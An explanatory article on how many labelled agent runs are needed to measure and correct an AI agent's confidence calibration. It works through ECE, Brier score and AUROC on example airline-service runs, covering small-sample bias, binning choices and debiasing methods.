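# How many agent runs it takes to measure and calibrate an agent's confidence, and how to pay for fewer

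## What is measured when an agent's confidence is calibrated?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, deciding at each step whether to call a tool, ask a question or finish. Companies use agents to edit code, manage databases and answer customers. Because an agent's actions have consequences, the people who rely on it want to know how likely it is to have done a particular job correctly. Many agents can give this probability as a number. An agent is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it succeeds, so about 80% of the jobs to which it gives 80% confidence should succeed. Checking this requires complete runs with known outcomes, and the practical difficulty is usually that there are few of them, because each run is slow and expensive.

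### A run, its label and its confidence score

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, from the first step to success, failure or cut-off. Many papers call this a trajectory. In one run, an agent at an airline's service desk might handle a customer's request to leave earlier on Friday. It asks for her customer number, looks up the booking with a database tool, reads the fare rules, searches for seats, proposes a departure, waits for her consent and writes the change into the database.

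The label is the recorded outcome of the run, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The benchmark τ-bench, which simulates this sort of customer service, assigns the label mechanically. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a run succeeds only if the final state of the database matches a target state, so a polite conversation that ends with the wrong fare on the booking gets a 0. If the target is wrong, the label can be wrong too. An earlier audit had found errors, including some wrong answer keys, in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. The agents' calibration improved markedly on the cleaned set, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

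The confidence score is the estimated chance, from 0 to 1, that the task succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate itself after finishing. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected estimates before the work began, at three points during it and at the end, each time asking a separate agent built on the same model.

Confidence can also be scored at each step, and the step scores then have to be combined into one number for the run. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, compared three ways to do this. For a standard agent doing simulated household tasks, the calibration error was 0.306 using the last step's confidence, 0.286 using the average and 0.255 using the lowest. Multiplying the step scores can fail badly, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show with an example in *Uncertainty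 Quantification for LLM Agents*. Suppose one hidden coin flip decides whether both steps of a two-step run succeed or both fail. A confidence of 0.5 at each step is then perfectly calibrated, but the product is 0.25, while the run succeeds half the time. Calibrated step scores therefore do not guarantee a calibrated score for the run. From here on, a confidence score means one number for a whole run.

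### Four measures on ten runs

A score is calibrated if, among all runs with confidence p, a share p succeed. Calibration is a property of groups of runs, because a forecast of 0.7 for a single case is always off by either 0.3 or 0.7 (Lane, 2025, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*). Lane's review counts 82 calibration metrics. Studies of agents mostly rely on a few, and four of these can be worked out by hand on the ten invented runs below, seven of which succeed.

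| Run | Customer's request | Confidence | Label | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move a flight to an earlier departure | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | Add a checked bag | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | Cancel a refundable ticket | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | Change a seat | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | Correct a misspelt name | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 6 | Rebook a family of four after a cancelled leg | 0.90 | 0 | 0.8100 |
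| 7 | Upgrade one leg with a voucher | 0.85 | 1 | 0.0225 |
| 8 | Change the date of a return flight | 0.85 | 1 | 0.0225 |
| 9 | Refund a ticket bought with two payment methods | 0.80 | 0 | 0.6400 |
| 10 | Change a ticket that the fare rules lock | 0.80 | 0 | 0.6400 |

The signed gap is mean confidence minus the observed success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence. The ten scores average 0.895 and the success rate is 0.70, so the gap is +0.195.

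The expected calibration error, or ECE, looks for gaps within groups of similar confidence. It sorts the runs into bins and averages the absolute gap, weighting each bin by the runs it holds:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

Here N is the number of runs and n_b the number in bin b. With bins 0.1 wide, runs 1 to 6 fall into the top bin, where mean confidence is 0.942 and five of six succeed (0.833), a gap of 0.108. Runs 7 to 10 have mean confidence 0.825 and a success rate of 0.5, a gap of 0.325. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.108 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.195. It equals the signed gap because both bins err in the same direction. When bins err in opposite directions, their errors partly cancel in the signed gap but not in the ECE. Kaddour and colleagues found this with Claude Opus 4.5, which three quarters of the way through its runs was on average 10 points too pessimistic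 but had an ECE of 0.21. The ECE also depends on where the bin edges lie. With bins 0.05 wide, the same ten runs have an ECE of 0.305, partly because nearly empty bins inflate it, an effect known as binning bias.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and label, the average of the table's last column, which comes to 0.215. Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that in expectation no forecast does better than the true probability. (Rabanser and colleagues report both ECE and Brier score subtracted from 1, so that higher is better; their figures need turning round before any comparison.)

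AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failed one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Seven successes and three failures make 21 pairs. Run 6, a failure at 0.90, ranks below the five successes at 0.95 but above runs 7 and 8, so it accounts for five correct pairs. Runs 9 and 10 rank below all seven successes and account for seven each. The AUROC is therefore 19/21, or 0.905, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. Real agents seldom do so well. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.69 for the stated confidence of two models in two service domains of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench.

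This score ranks runs well but is badly calibrated. Giving every run a confidence of 0.70 does the reverse. The signed gap and ECE are both zero, as in Lane's illustration, where ten cases at 0.7, seven of them correct, are perfectly calibrated. But every pair of runs is now tied, so the AUROC is 0.5 under the usual convention of counting a tie as half a correct pair. (The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print counts only strict wins, which would give a constant score an AUROC of zero.) The Brier score is 0.210, almost the same as the overconfident agent's 0.215, although one set of scores is miscalibrated and the other doesn't rank runs at all. Lin and colleagues recall an old decomposition that explains this. It splits the Brier score into a term for miscalibration, a term for how well the forecast separates easy cases from hard ones, and a term fixed by the success rate, here 0.7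 × 0.3 = 0.21. A single Brier score therefore cannot show whether miscalibration or poor separation is responsible.

Which fault matters depends on what the airline wants to do. The constant 0.70 is better for estimating how many of next month's thousand requests will go wrong. If staff can check four runs out of ten, the overconfident score is better, because the four lowest-scored runs contain two of the three failures, whereas four random runs contain 1.2 on average. Both kinds of score occur in practice. In the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues, the rule that ranked GPT-5.2-Codex's runs best (AUROC 0.68) took the more optimistic of two estimates and had the worst ECE, 0.44. A prompt telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered the ECE to 0.30, but the AUROC was only 0.55. The AUROCs are based on only 35 successes, so their order is less certain than that of the ECEs.

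Ten runs are also far too few to measure any of this reliably. If the answer key for run 6 were wrong and the agent had rebooked the family correctly, correcting that one label would reduce the signed gap from 0.195 to 0.095 and raise the AUROC to a perfect 1.

### Bias, standard error and power

The success rate is the simplest example of how a small sample affects a measurement, because it involves no confidence scores. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks in the long run, and we observe 50 runs on 50 different tasks. Some samples of 50 will contain 31 successes, others 38. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a success rate p over n independent runs it is √(p(1 − p)/n), and √(0.7 × 0.3/50) gives about 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points. Roughly 95% of such samples land within two standard errors of the true rate, so this agent can easily show a success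 rate anywhere from 57% to 83%. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

Bias is an error that stays when the sample grows or the study is repeated, because it pushes every result the same way. The observed success rate is unbiased as long as every run counts. For an agent with a true success rate of 70%, it averages 70% over many studies of 50 runs. If the evaluators drop the runs that hit the time limit, and those are mostly failures, the rate will be too high by the same amount on average with 50 runs or 1,000. ECE uses absolute values, which prevent chance gaps between confidence and success rate from cancelling, so even a perfectly calibrated agent will show a positive ECE in a finite sample.

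Statistical power is the probability that a study of a given size detects a difference that exists. Suppose an agent states 80% confidence on average, but its true success rate is 70%. By the usual 5% convention, the study detects the gap if the observed success rate is more than 1.96 standard errors below 80%, with the standard error calculated as if the true rate were 80%. The last column of this table gives the probability that this happens.

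| Runs | Standard error at 70% success | Range of about 95% of samples | Chance of detecting the 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 points | 57% to 83% | 43% |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 61% to 79% | 70% |
| 300 | 2.6 points | 65% to 75% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 67% to 73% | over 99% |

With 50 runs, a study of this agent would more often than not find no significant miscalibration, even though the agent is miscalibrated. Large gaps take far fewer runs to detect. On Kaddour and colleagues' 100 coding tasks, agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success after the work was done but achieved 35%. The standard error of that success rate is 4.8 points and the gap is about eight times as large, so the agents are almost certainly overconfident, at least on tasks of that kind. All these figures assume that the runs are independent. Repeated runs of one task, or steps within a run,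 are not independent, so each adds less information.

### Fitting, setting a threshold and evaluating

Labelled runs serve three purposes, and a study that covers all three needs separate runs for each. The first is recalibration, which fits a function that turns raw confidence into better calibrated confidence. The second is choosing a threshold, the score above which the airline lets the agent finish without a human check. A conformal threshold is set from the ranked scores of past runs and comes with a stated limit on the error rate. The third is evaluation, which estimates how the finished system will do on new runs.

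The simplest recalibration subtracts the signed gap from every score. In the ten-run table, subtracting 0.195 brings the signed gap to zero and lowers the ECE from 0.195 to 0.104 and the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.177. The AUROC stays at 0.905 because subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking. But the same ten labels were used to calculate the correction and to evaluate it, so the signed gap was guaranteed to be zero. A more flexible function could turn 0.95 and 0.85 into 1, and 0.90 and 0.80 into 0, which would make every measure perfect on these ten runs. Yet a customer whose run scored 0.90 would hear that the change had certainly failed, and one whose run scored 0.85 would hear that it had certainly worked. The function fits chance outcomes in these ten runs, and only new runs would show that.

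Published figures can have the same problem in a milder form. Kaddour and colleagues report that Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, reduced the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's after-the-fact confidence from 0.42 to 0.01. They don't mention using separate runs to fit the curve. Fitting a curve of this type makes average confidence match the success rate on the fitting data almost automatically, but on 100 new tasks, chance alone would typically move the success rate by several points. The 0.01 therefore more plausibly shows how well the curve fits its own data than how large the error would be on new tasks. It still supports the main point they used it to make, that the bug-hunting prompt gave this model no information that a simple correction could not supply.

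The same mistake can happen when choosing a threshold. In the ten-run table, all five runs above a cut-off of 0.95 succeeded, but a group of runs that fails 30% of the time produces five straight successes about one time in six. Trying several cut-offs and keeping the one with the best results makes such luck more likely. The threshold should also be set on different runs from those used to fit the recalibration, because a fitted score tends to look better on the runs it was fitted to than on later ones. An airline with 300 labelled runs that uses 100 to fit the recalibration, 100 to set the threshold and 100 to evaluate the agent therefore evaluates it with the precision of 100 runs.

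This would be a minor problem for question answering, where each prompt yields one short answer and an answer key can label thousands of them. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) note in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* that an agent run needs many model calls, live tools and often a person to judge the outcome. Oh and colleagues add that runs can exceed a hundred steps and that a person may need a couple of hours just to understand how a task is set up.

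Cross-validation is the usual way to get more use from a small set of runs, and Zhang, Xiong and Wu use it to evaluate their recalibration method. It divides the runs into, say, five parts, fits on four, evaluates on the one left out, and repeats until each part has been left out once. Every run is used for fitting and for evaluation, but never for both in the same round. A threshold chosen afterwards from the pooled scores still needs fresh runs to test it.

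## How far off is a calibration error computed from few runs?

An airline that splits 300 labelled runs three ways has 100 left to evaluate its agent. Even if the agent is perfectly calibrated, its ECE over 100 runs and ten bins will average about 0.12. Anyone who mistakes that figure for miscalibration will try to correct an agent that is already calibrated. The error is predictable because it depends mostly on the number of runs and bins.

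### Why a calibrated agent has a positive ECE

Suppose an agent states a confidence very close to 0.7 on every run and succeeds on 70% of them. If 100 of its runs are sorted by confidence and split into ten bins of ten (called equal-mass bins because each holds the same number of runs), a bin has seven successes on average, but only about 27% of bins have exactly seven. In the rest, the success rate differs from the mean confidence by about 0.1 or more, in either direction. These differences largely cancel in the signed gap, but they don't cancel in the ECE because it averages their absolute values.

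The size of the effect follows in three steps. With n runs and B equal-mass bins, each bin holds n/B runs, so the standard error of its success rate is √(p(1 − p)B/n). If the chance deviations follow a normal distribution, their average absolute size is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times that standard error. The ECE averages these absolute deviations over the bins, and since every bin has the same expected deviation, the average is the same too:

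expected ECE of a calibrated agent ≈ √(2/π) × √(p(1 − p)B/n)

For p = 0.7 and ten bins, this comes to 1.16/√n. The table also shows an agent that always states 0.8 and succeeds 70% of the time. For that agent, the calculation uses a normal distribution centred on 0.10 instead of 0.

| Runs | Runs per bin | Average ECE, calibrated agent | Average ECE, agent overconfident by 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
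| 50 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The calibrated agent's average measured calibration error falls below 0.05 at about 535 runs and below 0.02 at about 3,340. With 50 or 100 runs, the two agents' averages differ by less than 0.03, even though one is perfectly calibrated and the other's confidence is off by ten points on every job.

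The bias shrinks as the agent's calibration gets worse, because a large true gap pushes nearly all bins to the same side, and taking absolute values then changes little. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) shows this with simulated models whose true calibration is known, and warns that it makes measured improvements unreliable. By the formula, if an agent is overconfident by 0.20 and a correction removes the whole error, the ECE on 100 runs would average 0.21 before the correction and 0.12 after it. The improvement would appear to be 0.10, half its true size.

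The formula treats runs as independent and uses the normal distribution, which is a rough approximation for small bins. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives an expected ECE of 0.173 instead of 0.164 at 50 runs, and 0.112 instead of 0.116 at 100. The formula also assumes that every bin has the same success rate. If a calibrated agent's scores are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1, the expected ECE is about a tenth lower, because outcomes vary less when the success rate is near 1.

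Measurements on real models show the same pattern. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, drew 100 random subsets at each of several sizes from 771 items. The average ECE fell from 0.263 with 50 items to 0.252 with 100 and 0.240 with 500. It changed little because the model was badly calibrated. The spread between subsets matters more here, with a standard deviation of 0.038 for 50 items and 0.008 for 500. The 0.008 is too low, because subsets of 500 drawn from the same 771 items overlap heavily. Samples of 500 fresh items would give about 0.013.

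### Too few bins hide real errors

Using fewer bins reduces the bias, but a wide bin can hide miscalibration. Suppose the airline's agent states 0.72 confidence for refunds, half of which succeed, and 0.78 for seat changes, all of which succeed. If the bin from 0.7 to 0.8 holds equal numbers of both, its mean confidence and success rate are both 0.75, so the measured gap is zero. Yet the agent's confidence is 0.22 too high for refunds and 0.22 too low for seat changes.

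Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, without sampling noise, the binned calibration error is never higher than the true error. They also proved that for any set of bins there is a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In an experiment, they recalibrated an image classifier on 20,000 photographs, chose the bins with another 5,000 and measured the error on 25,000 more. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

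The two errors therefore act in opposite directions, and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives a bound for each. The upward bias is at most a constant times √(bins/runs), and the understatement is at most a constant times the bin width. The second bound has to assume a limit on how sharply the gap can change between neighbouring scores, because otherwise the extreme case of Kumar and colleagues would violate it. With 100 runs and ten bins, the upward bias is usually the bigger problem. It is about 0.12 for a calibrated agent, whereas the understatement for the photographs was a few hundredths.

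The estimate also depends on how the evaluator places the bins. Equal-width bins, the usual choice, each cover the same stretch of the confidence scale and can hold very different numbers of runs, while equal-mass bins each hold about the same number. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, compared the two in simulations based on image classifiers. Equal-mass bins had the smaller bias on all three datasets, and they recommend abandoning equal-width bins.

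Their result should be applied to agents with some care, because they square the gaps, while the ordinary ECE takes absolute values. With squared gaps, a bin's chance contribution is its weight, n_b/n, times the variance of its success rate, p(1 − p)/n_b. The n_b cancels, so a bin with two runs adds as much noise as a bin with 200. Equal-width binning leaves many bins nearly empty when most scores are high, as they were for these classifiers. In the ordinary ECE, a bin's chance contribution grows with √n_b, so nearly empty bins add less. If 100 runs of the 70% agent fall into five bins as 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5, the expected ECE is 0.073, compared with 0.082 for five bins of 20.

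For agents, the stronger objection to equal-width bins is that they hide errors, because stated confidence tends to crowd near the top of the scale. If nearly all scores lie above 0.9, nearly all runs fall into one of ten equal-width bins, and the airline learns little more from the ECE than from the signed gap. Five equal-mass bins are a reasonable compromise for 100 runs, although they still leave a bias of 0.08.

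### Subtracting the bias

Kumar and colleagues adopted a correction for this problem from the weather forecasting literature. It estimates the squared calibration error. For each bin, it squares the gap between mean confidence and success rate, then subtracts r(1 − r)/(m − 1), where r is the bin's success rate and m is the number of runs in it. The subtracted term is an unbiased estimate of how much chance adds to the squared gap on average. The final estimate is the average of the results across bins, weighted by each bin's share of the runs.

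In the ten airline runs from the first section, the correction removes all of the measured squared error. With bins 0.1 wide, the upper bin had six runs and a gap of 0.108. The squared gap is 0.0117 and the correction is 0.0278, which leaves −0.0160. The lower bin had four runs and a gap of 0.325, so its squared gap is 0.1056 and its correction is 0.0833, which leaves 0.0223. Weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, the two remainders add up to −0.0007. Without the correction, the sum would be 0.049, and its square root of 0.22 is close to the ECE of 0.195. A true squared error cannot be negative, so these ten runs show no miscalibration beyond what chance would produce.

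Kumar and colleagues proved that estimating the squared calibration error to within half its value takes a number of samples proportional to the number of bins without the correction, and to the square root of the number of bins with it. Each bin adds bias to the uncorrected total, whereas the noise that remains after the correction is positive in some bins and negative in others, so it partly cancels. The proof assumes that no bin is nearly empty. It doesn't give the constants, so an evaluator can't use it to decide whether 100 runs are enough.

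They recalibrated a classifier on 3,000 photographs, measured its calibration error on 7,000 others and treated the result as the true value. They then drew a thousand small samples of each size from the 7,000 and compared both estimates with the true value. With 100 bins, the corrected estimate was much closer. With ten bins, which agent studies tend to use, the results were mixed, though the corrected estimate avoided the worst errors.

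For the ordinary ECE, with absolute values, they found no formula for the bias and estimated it by simulation instead:

1. Compute the ECE as usual.
2. For each bin, draw a new success rate from a normal distribution centred on the observed one, with the standard error for that bin.
3. Recompute the ECE with the drawn rates, repeat many times and take the average.
4. Subtract from the original ECE the amount by which this average exceeds it.

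They call this a heuristic, and for a calibrated agent step 4 removes only 41% of the bias. The observed success rates already contain chance error, and the simulation adds an equal amount, which makes the average gap √2 times as large rather than twice as large. For the calibrated agent with 100 runs, the ECE would fall from 0.116 to about 0.07. On image data, with 15 or 100 bins, the corrected ECE was still much closer to the true value than the uncorrected one.

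### Letting the data choose the bins

Roelofs and colleagues proposed a different remedy, the monotonic sweep. It starts with two equal-mass bins and increases the number by one until some bin has a lower success rate than the bin below it, then goes back to the previous number. They reason that a reasonable model should succeed more often when its confidence is higher, so a dip is probably noise caused by bins that are too small.

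On the ten airline runs, the sweep accepts two, three and four bins if the lower bins get any leftover runs. With five bins of two runs, the success rates are 0, 1, 0.5, 1 and 1, so the sweep stops at four bins and gives an ECE of 0.235, higher than before. With so few runs, the sweep and the debiased estimator can give very different results.

To compare the estimators, Roelofs and colleagues simulated models with a known calibration error. They fitted a smooth distribution to the confidence scores of ten trained image classifiers and a smooth curve to the success rate at each score, then calculated the true error from the two. They drew 1,000 artificial datasets of each size and compared the average estimate with the true error. The sweep's average bias, ignoring sign, was about 30% smaller than that of the debiased squared estimator, and its advantage was greatest in the smallest samples.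 When the simulated models were perfectly calibrated, the debiased estimator did better. The best number of bins for those models was four or fewer, and the sweep usually chose too many.

So the better estimator depends on how miscalibrated the agent is, which is what the evaluator wants to find out. The sweep is probably better for an agent that nobody has recalibrated, because its calibration error is likely to be large. After recalibration, the debiased estimator is safer. The sweep's theoretical justification also applies only to models trained to maximise the likelihood of the correct answer, and the percentage a language model writes after a booking doesn't come from that kind of training.

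Neither method makes estimates from very small samples reliable. With 200 samples and ordinary equal-width bins, Roelofs and colleagues found that an estimate of 12% could come from a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the scores were distributed. In a separate simulation, they tested how well estimators detected miscalibration at a 5% false-alarm rate. With fewer than 500 samples, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 samples, even with the sweep.

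### Smoothed estimators and separate data

Binning can put runs with scores of 0.799 and 0.801 in different groups. Kernel estimators avoid this by estimating the success rate at each score from a weighted average of nearby runs, with weights that shrink with distance. The evaluator has to choose how fast the weights shrink, which is much like choosing a bin width. Roelofs and colleagues tested one published kernel estimator. Of the estimators they compared, it had the lowest bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the highest for realistic ones. They suspect that its settings suited little besides the artificial example its inventors had tried it on.

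In *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) proved that computing a binned ECE is equivalent to fitting a curve to the test labels, with one adjustable height per bin, and then measuring the curve's average distance from perfect calibration. This gives a more general explanation of the bias. With ten bins and 50 runs, ten adjustable numbers are fitted to 50 outcomes, and a curve that flexible fits the noise in them. The equivalence also suggests two improvements.

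The first is to choose the number of bins by cross-validation, keeping the number that best predicts the data left out. On 3,000 artificial data points this selected 14 bins, so with 100 runs it would probably select far fewer. The second is to replace the bins with a smooth curve that has few adjustable numbers. In their experiments, curves such as Platt scaling, which has two, usually came closer to the true relation than bins did. For a calibrated agent with 100 runs, a curve with two adjustable numbers leaves a bias of about 0.05, roughly the same as two bins. But a simple curve misses any miscalibration whose shape it cannot follow.

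*V-ECE* (2026) describes a newer estimator that avoids the upward bias by using separate data to find the direction of each gap between confidence and accuracy. The size of the gap doesn't have to be known in advance. For an agent, the evaluator uses half of the runs to find the scores at which the agent is overconfident and those at which it is underconfident. On the other half, the evaluator averages confidence minus label at the scores where the agent was overconfident in the first half, and label minus confidence elsewhere.

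If the agent is calibrated, the estimate averages zero over many studies, because chance errors in the second half of the runs are independent of the directions chosen from the first half. If the first half gets a direction wrong, the estimate comes out too low, in proportion to the true gap at those scores. Such mistakes are most likely where the gap is small, so they usually lower the estimate only a little. The method therefore tends to give too low a figure, whereas the ordinary ECE tends to give too high a one. Its main drawback with 100 runs is noise, since 50 runs leave a standard error of about 0.065. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results removes some of that noise.

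### Comparing the ECE with a simulated calibrated agent

An evaluator can also leave the ECE as it is and work out what a calibrated agent would have scored. The procedure is simple:

1. Keep the confidence scores that the agent stated.
2. Give each run a random label, 1 with a probability equal to its confidence and 0 otherwise.
3. Compute the ECE of these artificial runs with the same bins.
4. Repeat a thousand times or more.
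5. Compare the observed ECE with the results.

Lane describes a version of this called consistency resampling. The reference is the average of the simulated ECEs, and the p-value is the share of them that are at least as large as the observed ECE. Lane advises using the p-value to understand the data rather than to declare a model calibrated or not at a fixed cutoff, because with enough data every real model fails the test.

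The ten airline runs are few enough to calculate every possible outcome instead of simulating. A perfectly calibrated agent that stated those ten scores would have an average ECE of 0.113. The observed ECE was 0.195, but a calibrated agent would have an ECE at least that high 9% of the time. The ten runs therefore don't establish miscalibration at the usual 5% level, which agrees with the debiased estimate.

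The same comparison changes how to read published results. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) ran agents built on Gemma 4 31B on several benchmarks. The agents stated a confidence at every step, and to compute the ECE the researchers averaged these into one score per run, giving early steps more weight. On 201 runs of τ²-bench, the agents succeeded 44% of the time but were almost always close to certain, and the ECE was 0.537. Recalibration reduced it to 0.082. The table compares 0.082 and two other figures with what the formula predicts for a perfectly calibrated score with the same success rate and ten bins. StrategyQA and HotpotQA are sets of questions that take several steps of reasoning to answer.

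| Benchmark | Runs | Success rate | ECE after recalibration | Expected from a calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 201 | 44% | 0.082 | 0.088 |
| HotpotQA | 1,529 | 58% | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| StrategyQA | 2,229 | 84% | 0.055 | 0.019 |

On τ²-bench the recalibrated score has the highest ECE of the three, but it is no higher than chance would produce for a perfectly calibrated score. On StrategyQA the ECE is the lowest, but it is nearly three times the value expected by chance, so some miscalibration almost certainly remains. The expected values are upper estimates because runs with identical scores must share a bin, which may have left fewer than ten bins. With five bins, the expected value for τ²-bench would be 0.06.

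An ECE can also be suspiciously small. Kaddour and colleagues report 0.01 after Platt scaling, but at their success rate a perfectly calibrated score would have an average ECE of 0.12 on 100 new tasks with ten bins, and about 0.04 even if every run fell into a single bin. Raghu and colleagues fitted on separate runs, but also report a tiny ECE, 0.001, for one recalibrated τ²-bench score. They had split the runs so that both halves contained the same share of successes, which removes one of the chance differences that new runs would bring.

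The n in these calculations is the number of runs with a label, which can be much smaller than the total number of runs. In the same study, only 163 of 500 runs on WebShop, a simulated online shop, ended with an outcome. Another 145 hit the 30-step limit, and 192 stopped because the software could not read the agent's output. Going from 500 runs to 163 raises the expected ECE of a calibrated agent by 75%. The unlabeled runs also differ from the labeled ones. Those that hit the limit were three times as long as the completed runs, although the agent's average confidence in the two groups differed by only 0.007. For an airline, an unfinished booking is a failed booking, so it can label all such runs 0 and keep every run in the sample.

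### Which measure needs the fewest runs?

If the agent errs in the same direction throughout, the signed gap needs fewer runs than the ECE to detect the miscalibration. For the earlier example of an agent that states 0.8 and succeeds on 70% of its tasks, a test of the signed gap detects the overconfidence in about 43% of studies with 50 runs, 70% with 100 and 98% with 300. A test that compares the ten-bin ECE with its simulated reference detects it in about 33%, 49% and 89% of studies. The signed gap does better because it averages over all runs, while the ECE splits them into ten small groups and adds up the noise of each.

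The signed gap loses this advantage when overconfidence and underconfidence cancel. If an agent states 0.9 confidence for routine requests and 0.5 for complicated ones, in equal numbers, and succeeds on 70% of both, its signed gap is zero however many runs there are. Its ECE is 0.20, which 100 runs in two bins would clearly show.

The Brier score has no binning bias, which is useful with few runs, but most of it reflects how unpredictable the tasks are. For the agent above, replacing every 0.8 with 0.7 lowers the expected Brier score by only 0.01, from 0.22 to 0.21. Comparing both scores on the same runs removes some of the noise, but detecting the improvement with 80% probability still takes about 660 runs. Detecting that 0.8 is wrong from the signed gap takes about 140. The Brier comparison needs more runs because 0.7 is the better forecast only if the success rate is below 0.75, so the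 agent's true rate of 0.7 has to be distinguished from 0.75 instead of from 0.8. Halving the distance takes roughly four times the runs.

Raghu and colleagues argue for proper scores more strongly. Their trajectory proper score rates the agent's confidence at each step against the run's final outcome, then averages the step scores with more weight on early steps. A step's score is usually the logarithm of the confidence if the run succeeds, and of one minus the confidence if it fails. On the 201 τ²-bench runs, recalibration changed AUROC by 0.01 (0.3 standard errors) and the trajectory score by 5.67 (43 standard errors). *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, a version listed for ICML 2026, reports the same figures.

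The contrast is real but is weak evidence of how many runs each measure needs. Recalibrating with an increasing curve doesn't change the ranking, so it wouldn't change the AUROC at any sample size. The AUROC moved here only because the two halves of the data received slightly different curves.

The change of 43 standard errors is also large in great part because the score is logarithmic. An agent that states a confidence of 1 and fails would receive an infinite penalty, so the researchers capped confidence at 0.999999, which makes the worst penalty 13.8. Many of these agents' statements were at or near 1, and more than half of the runs failed. A cap of 0.999 would have halved the worst penalty. The 43 is also hard to reproduce. For the average score to be −6.35 before recalibration, failed runs must have averaged about −11.4 and successful runs close to 0. Resampling 201 whole runs from groups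 this different gives a standard error of about 0.4, which makes the change about 14 standard errors. Resampling single steps, or successes and failures separately, would produce a larger ratio. By the same rough calculation, the Brier score of the run-level confidence improved by about eight standard errors. All of these results are decisive, because an agent that is nearly certain and fails more than half the time is easy to detect with any measure that uses the probabilities themselves.

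After recalibration, the trajectory score was only 0.008 better than that of a constant forecast equal to the overall success rate, so the agents' confidence carried almost no usable information about which runs would succeed. Yet the constant had the better ECE, exactly zero compared with 0.082 for the recalibrated score, because its value came from the same labels used to compute the ECE.

There are still good reasons to report the ECE. It is the most widely used calibration measure, so a study that omits it is hard to compare with others. Unlike a Brier or logarithmic score, it is in units of probability that an operations manager can understand. It also detects errors that cancel in the signed gap. With few runs, it misleads most when reported alone. A report on the overconfident agent could state that the ECE was 0.14 on 100 runs with ten equal-mass bins, that a calibrated agent with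 the same scores would average 0.10, and that the signed gap was +0.10. Readers can then see that most of the 0.14 would be expected even from a calibrated agent, and that the evidence of overconfidence comes mainly from the signed gap.

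## How many failures does a stable AUROC need?

To decide which runs its staff should check, an airline needs the AUROC, which measures how well the confidence scores rank successful runs above failed ones. The signed gap and the ECE don't measure this. The precision of an AUROC depends more on the number of failures than on the total number of runs. If the agent succeeds on 70% of its tasks, 50 runs contain about 15 failures, and an AUROC of 0.70 measured on those runs is uncertain by about ±0.17.

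### Why the rarer outcome sets the precision

The AUROC is the share of success-failure pairs in which the agent is more confident about the success. With 35 successes and 15 failures there are 525 pairs, but they aren't independent, because each failure belongs to 35 of them. If the agent happens to be very confident about one failure, it gets most of those 35 wrong at once. The standard error of an AUROC of 0.7 would be √(0.7 × 0.3/525), or 0.02, if the pairs were independent, so the actual standard error is larger. Moving one failure from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top lowers the AUROC by 1/15, or 0.067, while moving one success from top to bottom lowers it by 1/35, or 0.029.

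James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published the usual formula for the standard error in 1982, for radiologists who rate how suspicious a scan looks. Here failed runs take the place of diseased patients:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (F − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (S − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (F × S)

SE is the standard error, A the true AUROC, F the number of failed runs and S the number of successful ones. Q₁ is the chance that two random failures both score below one random success, and Q₂ is the chance that one random failure scores below two random successes. Hanley and McNeil approximated these as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). The first term is the noise that independent failure-success pairs would have, and the other two add the noise from pairs that share a run.

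For A = 0.7, Q₁ is 0.538 and Q₂ is 0.576. With 15 failures and 35 successes, the numerator is 0.21 + 14 × 0.0485 + 34 × 0.0865 = 3.83. Dividing by 525 gives 0.0073, so the standard error is 0.085 and the 95% interval is ±0.17. An observed AUROC of 0.70 is then compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.53, hardly better than chance, to 0.87. With 100 failures and 100 successes, the interval narrows to ±0.07.

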